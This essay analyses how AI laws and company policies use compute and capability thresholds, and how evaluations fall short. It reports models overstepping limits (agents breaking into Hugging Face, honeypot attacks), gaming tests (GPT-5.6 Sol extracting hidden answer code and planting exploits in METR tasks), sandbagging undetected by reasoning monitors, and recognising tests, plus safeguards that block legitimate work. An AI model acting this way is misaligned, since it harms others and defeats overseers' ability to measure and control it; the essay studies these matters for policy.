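Hooker's argument starts from cases in which small models overtook large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, on a public leaderboard in 2024. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute to train, because its developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3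 8B. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but comparing the models by parameter count exaggerates the change.

She then listed what a model's total training compute leaves out or distorts, including better data, new network designs and techniques applied after training, such as letting a model use tools or reason at length. Scaling laws also predict a model's average error much better than any particular skill, so a legislator who sets a compute threshold in advance is guessing which abilities will appear at that level.

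When Hooker was writing, no company had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so her critique of the US threshold was largely a forecast. Later events supported part of it. In 2025 OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which was generally more capable, but Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* that the newer model had probably used less training compute. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, where extra compute was bringing larger gains at the time. By that estimate, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

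The expert group behind California's June 2025 report also took up her concern that a single compute threshold can catch low-risk models and miss dangerous ones. Under the group's approach, as the law firm FBM illustrates it in *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a small model that helps design malware would trigger scrutiny, while a large one used only for business analytics might not.

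Compute still matters, though. The largest companies kept building bigger clusters, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5. Among models of the same generation, one with ten times the compute of another is still usually more capable. Hooker's critique is strongest for comparisons between models from different years, which a fixed threshold in law makes unavoidable.

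### Leading models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the threshold in all three state laws misses most of the new models from one of the companies those laws were written for.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so "most" could mean the small and medium models Anthropic sells, with the most powerful one still above the threshold. He also did not explain how he had counted. A model's total depends on whether it includes reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic data and the training of a larger teacher model. A company could train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and release only student models that each fall below 10^26.

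Anthropic also has an interest in making this claim, because it supports a federal bill with a lower threshold and the claim helps the case for that bill. However, the claim is consistent with Epoch AI's May 2026 list, which had no Anthropic model above 10^26, though Epoch's figures are partly estimates. The claim is plausible, but it needs figures that outsiders could check.

One training run above 10^26 operations, even an unfinished one, is enough to bring Anthropic under California's SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to "frontier models", which the law defines as those above the threshold. On McCandlish's account, any such report would be voluntary in California for most of the Claude models of 2026. The lower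 European threshold may well cover them.

California's legislators did foresee some risks below the threshold. One of SB 53's formal findings is that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need new legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The finding does not mention a leading company whose newest models fall below the threshold. The legislature had also removed two provisions that might have helped. The California State Assembly records that amendments excluded all models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

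McCandlish also cited a California review that, by his account, found that reliance on the 10^26 line had left incidents such as the Hugging Face attack outside the law's scope. In that attack, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review is probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

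The finding makes sense if the model behind the attack was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI is probably a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI places above the threshold. But SB 53's rule on loss of control covers only frontier models, so OpenAI would not have to report an attack by a model below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might have brought the model under the law without making the attack reportable. According to National Law Review's summary of the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company will rarely do. Another clause covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and that could fit some attacks of this kind.

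The agency's recommendations partly address both problems. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists wider reporting of safety incidents and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical ones, down from 15 days. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which a training total doesn't capture.

It is less clear whom the new rules would cover. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". UA.News, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. The compute number loses much of its importance in California if the standards cover every company, but if they cover only major developers, someone still has to define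 "major" and "advanced". The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

When a law like SB 53 misses a model, the state also gets less information. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. They list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. If the threshold excludes most new models from a leading developer, the state will know least about recent methods, such as distillation and heavy reinforcement learning, that make models more capable for a given amount of compute.

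### The dispute over 10^25

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. In October 2026, a draft federal bill circulating in Congress would have classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked it on social media as "Anthropic-written". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if it applied only to true frontier companies.

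Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. He pointed out that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. He argued that compliance has fixed costs, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small rival, so a safety law might protect established companies from competition, including the one that supports the bill.

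Sacks's figure of 10^27 is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement unless the leading Claude models are exceptions to McCandlish's "most", or other companies use far more compute than Anthropic does. Both men are advocates in the dispute, and neither breaks down his number. Even if Sacks is right, models trained with 10^25 FLOP are not necessarily harmless. At g = 6, a developer could match today's 10^27 models with 10^25 FLOP in 2.6 years. At Scher's figure of 60, it would take 13 or 14 months, about as long as a bill may need to pass and take effect.

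Sacks has a good point about the bill's future reach. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. Assuming the price of computation falls by a quarter each year, the same run would cost about $1.2 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. A fixed threshold would then cover ordinary commercial models. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado says that too broad a definition subjects such "relatively benign" models to unnecessary regulation.

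*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models worldwide will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26 (90% intervals). These numbers are large, but the models would come from far fewer companies than most of Silicon Valley, since one company may account for a dozen of them. The forecasts also suggest that the choice between the two thresholds matters less over time. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed about six times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26, but by the end of 2028 the ratio would be only a little over two.

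A federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP could cover start-ups if the law added the original training run to a later developer's fine-tuning, as California's definition appears to do. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and anyone can download it. A start-up that adapted it for a few thousand dollars could then become the developer of a model above 10^25, though still below 10^26. Unless a lower threshold comes with a clear rule on who is responsible for the original compute, Sacks's prediction becomes much more realistic.

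The effect of a lower threshold also depends heavily on whether the duties apply to every developer above it or, like California's heaviest duties, only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. If Congress set the threshold at 10^25 and added a similar revenue condition to all the main duties, the lower threshold would affect few start-ups. The cost argument would then apply mainly to medium-sized companies near the revenue limit.

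While considering SB 53, the California State Assembly raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. A high revenue limit makes a low compute threshold less burdensome but also less effective. It exempts small, efficient companies that learn from the leaders' outputs, and their models are among the most likely to reach a dangerous ability with 10^25 FLOP.

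## How capability thresholds work and where the tests fall short

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, so it doesn't go out of date when developers learn to do more with less compute. However, capability is harder to measure than compute. Anyone with the records can add up FLOP, but to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended computer system, someone, usually an employee of the company that built it, has to get the model to try and then decide what the result means.

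Most capability thresholds come from the companies' own safety policies, and legislators increasingly rely on them, as Illinois does. When OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, it described its existing policy as the foundation.

### OpenAI's cyber levels and Astra

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and announced the second in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

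In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits (methods of attack that use those flaws). It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

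OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In September it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026). In OpenAI's risk model for Astra, a malicious user might direct the model to attack someone, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second risk also exists inside the company, so the Critical level imposes duties during development.

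OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate expert-led tests, it attacked a hardened browser and took over the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

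The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the published examples come from a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that a model able to do this could also break into many others. The inference is reasonable, because browsers are among the most heavily attacked and best defended programs in the world. But a different company could have concluded from the same results that the model was not yet Critical.

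Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough also takes judgment. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model does), and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards have to stop the remaining 8.5%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and the level of assurance it requires unclear. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation.

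### Anthropic's two weapons levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. The distinction matters because a state or terrorist group can already find much of the science behind known weapons in print, while designing a new one takes rare expertise that a model might replace.

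Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test results it published with the model in September, treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 there. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts. It still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

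Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and the *System Card* for Opus 5 (2026) makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This saves work and is often sound, but a series of small improvements may cross a threshold even though no model looks much stronger than the one before it. Looking for specific weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, reduces this risk, provided that those weaknesses are what prevent the model from helping someone build the weapon.

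The starting point for these comparisons was also uncertain. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than earlier ones. It offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners.

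The exact wording of the threshold can decide a close case like this. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, since a model could save a good team months of work without being able to replace the best scientists.

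### Why a failed test proves little

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't find a way to bring out. It may also fail by chance. If a model fails a task in all 20 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A 14% success rate is very high for a cyberattack that someone can easily repeat.

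Weak elicitation can hide more than chance does. A model's results depend on its scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and lets it work in steps. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, notes that the threshold for the task was 100-fold, and that Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Had the testers not tried that scaffold, they would have recorded a lower ability for the same weights. Outside testers have particularly little time to look for better methods. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. (Gains that come from better tools and longer running times after release are a further problem.)

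Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Testers therefore can't assume that it will behave the same way after release, and its written reasoning may not show that it recognized the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

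A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning, in adversarial tests where staff pushed it to evade them. OpenAI's other results suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The sandbagging result is therefore evidence that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it has chosen to. Even so, a threshold that relies on low scores needs some way to show that the model did not sandbag.

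The same doubt affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI set up honeypots, tempting but forbidden targets, to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising a honeypot, and a score of zero is consistent with both.

Tests can also be too easy. An easy test can help rule out danger from a weak model, because a model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to guide someone through making a virus. But once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't show whether the model is dangerous. Testers call such a test saturated. ExploitBench is an example, since a model somewhat stronger than Astra and one far stronger would both score 100%.

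Harder tests take time to build, and in the meantime companies have to decide whether their models have reached a threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Anthropic's decision on whether Opus 4.6 had reached its next autonomy threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff and on general impressions. Such a survey has some value, because people who use a model every day notice failures that a benchmark misses. But the sample is small, and all 16 worked for a company that wanted to release the model. Little had changed by July, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, which complains that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic is "going on vibes".

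### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far a result can depend on the rules for scoring it. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR's researchers give the model many software tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

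success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the success rate is one-half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

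METR scored the results in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks, and METR considers that figure far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Excluding the attempts with cheating didn't solve the problem, because it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

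An invented example shows why the estimate moves so much. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of 8-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at √(8 × 16) ≈ 11.3 hours. Now suppose the model cheated in some of the failed attempts, and counting those as successes raises the rates to 65% and 60%. The curve becomes much flatter and doesn't reach 50% until about 60 hours. Rescoring 5% of the 8-hour attempts and 20% of the 16-hour attempts has multiplied the horizon by about five, to well beyond the 16-hour length of the longest tasks.

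The best way to score cheating depends on which capability the threshold covers. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it never did. But a model that can extract hidden code from a test environment has a skill that matters for cyberattacks, so these attempts are useful evidence for a cyber threshold even though they spoil a measurement of research ability. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

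METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion is probably right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own scores and on the assumption that the model had not jumped ahead of the trend, even though a sudden jump is one of the things a capability threshold is supposed to catch.

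METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its work on Opus 5.5, METR gathered evidence about AI research ability but did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic's system card accurately describes the outside findings as "consistent with" its own determination, but this is much weaker than confirmation.

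### Precaution when nobody can rule the danger out

Companies can respond to inconclusive tests by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold until better evidence shows that it hasn't. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). This rule reverses the burden of proof, because an ordinary threshold lets a model through without extra safeguards when a test is weak or inconclusive.

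OpenAI took the same approach with Astra before it had finished testing. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools). OpenAI made the full designation 25 days later, so the precaution was justified. It's much harder to tell with Opus 4. The absence of a known attack doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because they may have prevented one.

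Such precautions take a lot of compute and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

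Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's might slow or stop such work, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API, the connection that software developers use, stops. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests while it works on reducing false alarms. It sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so a hospital's security team may get a weaker model for finding the flaws that an attacker would use. Anthropic has verification programmes for security professionals and biologists to reduce this disruption.

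A simple way to weigh the two sides is to take the precaution when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguards. With invented figures, if p is 5% and H is $10 billion, the safeguards are worth up to $500 million. They can be worth having even though the model is probably harmless. But p is the number that the tests were supposed to supply, and C rises with every legitimate user whose work the safeguards interrupt. As models saturate more tests, companies will be unable to rule out more dangers, and the classification will give less and less information about which models actually have the ability.

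### Promises that companies can rewrite

A threshold in a company's policy depends on the company's commitment to act on it. OpenAI's delays to Astra show that a threshold can change what a company does. However, OpenAI defined the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were adequate. Its Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the process and recommends safeguards, is made up of OpenAI leaders.

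Under its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, weakened this pledge so that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But leading companies are often only months apart, so a pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead will rarely apply, and it won't apply when the companies are close together and competitive pressure is strongest. OpenAI has a similar clause. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility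 Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says in its announcement that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would make the adjustment public.

Version 3.0 also gave thresholds a smaller role. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic evaluated under the new policy. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, describes less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to discuss how this affects the previous report.

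An overall assessment has the advantage of including evidence that no test produced. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from misalignment (harmful behaviour that nobody asked for) in Mythos 5 as "very low". By September, it rated the risk from its latest models as "low", one step worse. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A fixed threshold for test scores would not have changed in response to those incidents.

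The drawback is that outsiders find it harder to tell when the company has broken its word. If a policy promises to stop at a certain test result, anyone who sees the result can check whether the company kept its promise. Critics can dispute a long report that weighs many considerations and concludes that the risk is acceptable, but it contains no single commitment they can show the company has broken.

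### The NSA's classified threshold

The US government now sets one kind of threshold instead of the companies. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, tells several agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It gives the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The order provides for sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate" (Federal Register, 2026), so a company may not learn how its own model did.

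The agencies had 60 days to develop the process, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Other cybersecurity measures accompanied it, including a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a deadline of 2 July for the clearinghouse.

Participation after the designation is voluntary. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, a developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before wider release, and the government can help choose "trusted partners" who get early access in that time. Developers can't refuse the designation itself, which might affect their customers and investors. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA makes the designation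 "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The government's approach that summer also included the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and a staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A staged release fits the order's scheme fairly well, because a limited group tries the model before everyone else. A suspension is a much stronger measure than the voluntary pre-release access the order describes, and it may also have side effects on safety. Mowshowitz suspected in July that "issues with the White House" had kept Anthropic from giving Fable the better classifiers it had built for Opus 5, which interrupted users 85% less often.

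Keeping test questions secret makes a test harder to game, because a developer can't train a model to fail specific questions without seeing them. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, and it might prevent attackers from learning something from a detailed cyber benchmark. But it doesn't protect against a model that recognises tests in general and underperforms on all of them.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. When Anthropic reworded CB-2, outsiders could compare the two versions and argue about whether the threshold had risen. If the NSA moved its threshold, nobody without clearance would know. A developer that received the label by mistake would have trouble proving the error, and the public could not tell whether an undesignated model had passed the test or had never been tested. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive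 Order* criticises the order on these grounds. Ropes & Gray point out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes technical standards.

Much less secrecy would be enough to prevent gaming. The test questions have to stay hidden, but the definition of the threshold can be public. OpenAI does roughly this with its cyber levels. It publishes the definition of Critical but keeps some of the tests for it private. If the definition were public, a developer could at least argue that its model didn't meet it, and Congress could ask the NSA why it had designated one model but not another with similar abilities.

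## How the same model carries different risks in different deployments

A capability test shows what a model did with a particular set of tools, safeguards and budget. The people who later run the model can change all of these. Risk therefore depends on both the model and the deployment, but a threshold is based only on the model.

Let R(m, d) be the risk from running model m in deployment d, and let A be the highest acceptable risk. A threshold is a safe limit only if

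R(m, d) ≤ A for every model m below the threshold and every permitted deployment d.

If risk always rises with the measured quantity, it is enough to check a model exactly at the threshold in the riskiest deployment that nobody prevents. This includes deployments that only the terms of service forbid, because a user can ignore a ban on cyberattacks.

The table below gives invented figures for the damage, in millions of dollars, that three models would cause in an average year. In this example, the acceptable level is $10 million.

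| Training compute | Filtered chatbot | Agent with tools and safeguards | Agent with tools and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.1 | 5 | 60 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 40 | 700 |

A regulator who considers only chatbots, the typical use, could set the limit at 10^26 FLOP. Someone could then run the largest model as an agent without safeguards and cause $700 million of damage a year. A regulator who considers the worst use has to set the limit at 10^24, which rules out three acceptable deployments: both larger models as chatbots, and the middle model as an agent with safeguards. Any limit on training compute either allows an unacceptable deployment or forbids an acceptable one.

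This is a much smaller problem for a trigger, because an inspector can ask how the developer plans to run the model.

The argument matters in practice only if the risk from one model varies widely between deployments. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where researchers can change one condition at a time and count successes.

### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it try again. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a certain cyberattack in one attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

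1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes one-half at the 35th attempt. This assumes that the chance stays the same, attempts are independent, failures have no consequences for the attacker, and the attacker can recognise a success. Independence is often the weakest of these assumptions. If the 2% is an average over targets, and the model always succeeds against one target in 50 and never against the others, then 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target still give only a 2% chance. If the model has a 4% chance against half the targets and none against the other half, 100 attempts give about 49%. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, because a model that misinterprets a problem once tends to do so again. But later attempts can also be more likely to succeed if they build on what earlier ones found.

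A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out, the overall chance of success never exceeds 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%. Success is easy to recognise in software, where an exploit either opens the system or doesn't. In biology, one attempt may take weeks and need a laboratory to judge the result. Repetition therefore probably adds much more to the risk of cyberattacks than to the risk of biological weapons.

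A user can also spend the extra computation on one long attempt. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limits that testers normally place on an agent's computation. According to the technology site The Decoder, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained the most. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that models kept completing more steps as their token budgets grew, up to the maximum of 100 million.

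For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, processing 100 million tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 0.0002% of the compute used to train it. Even if a law added inference to the training total, a run of this length would hardly change the total.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended company would be. AISI notes that the network has no active defenders and that agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. Failed attempts in the test therefore have almost no consequences, as in the 87% calculation.

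### Tools and surrounding software

The scaffold around a model, which some testers call a harness, can matter more than its budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

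| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights in a different harness. The technology site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. On games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. A limit on inference compute would therefore have restricted the weaker deployment first.

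Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. Sol's score also depended on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score.

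Solving puzzle games is harmless, and ARC Prize cautions that the games are far simpler than the real world. The benefit of better memory may also be unusually large in long games, where a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work things out again. But a cyberattack can be long in the same way, so better memory would probably help an attacker too.

A developer can't assume that a list of a model's tools at release is complete, because a model that can run its own code may write more. In a third setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote new tools for each game, including planners and search programs. In one maze game, it started with a program for finding a route, then added others to deal with combat and moving guards.

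### The skill of the user

A capable model doesn't help every user. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

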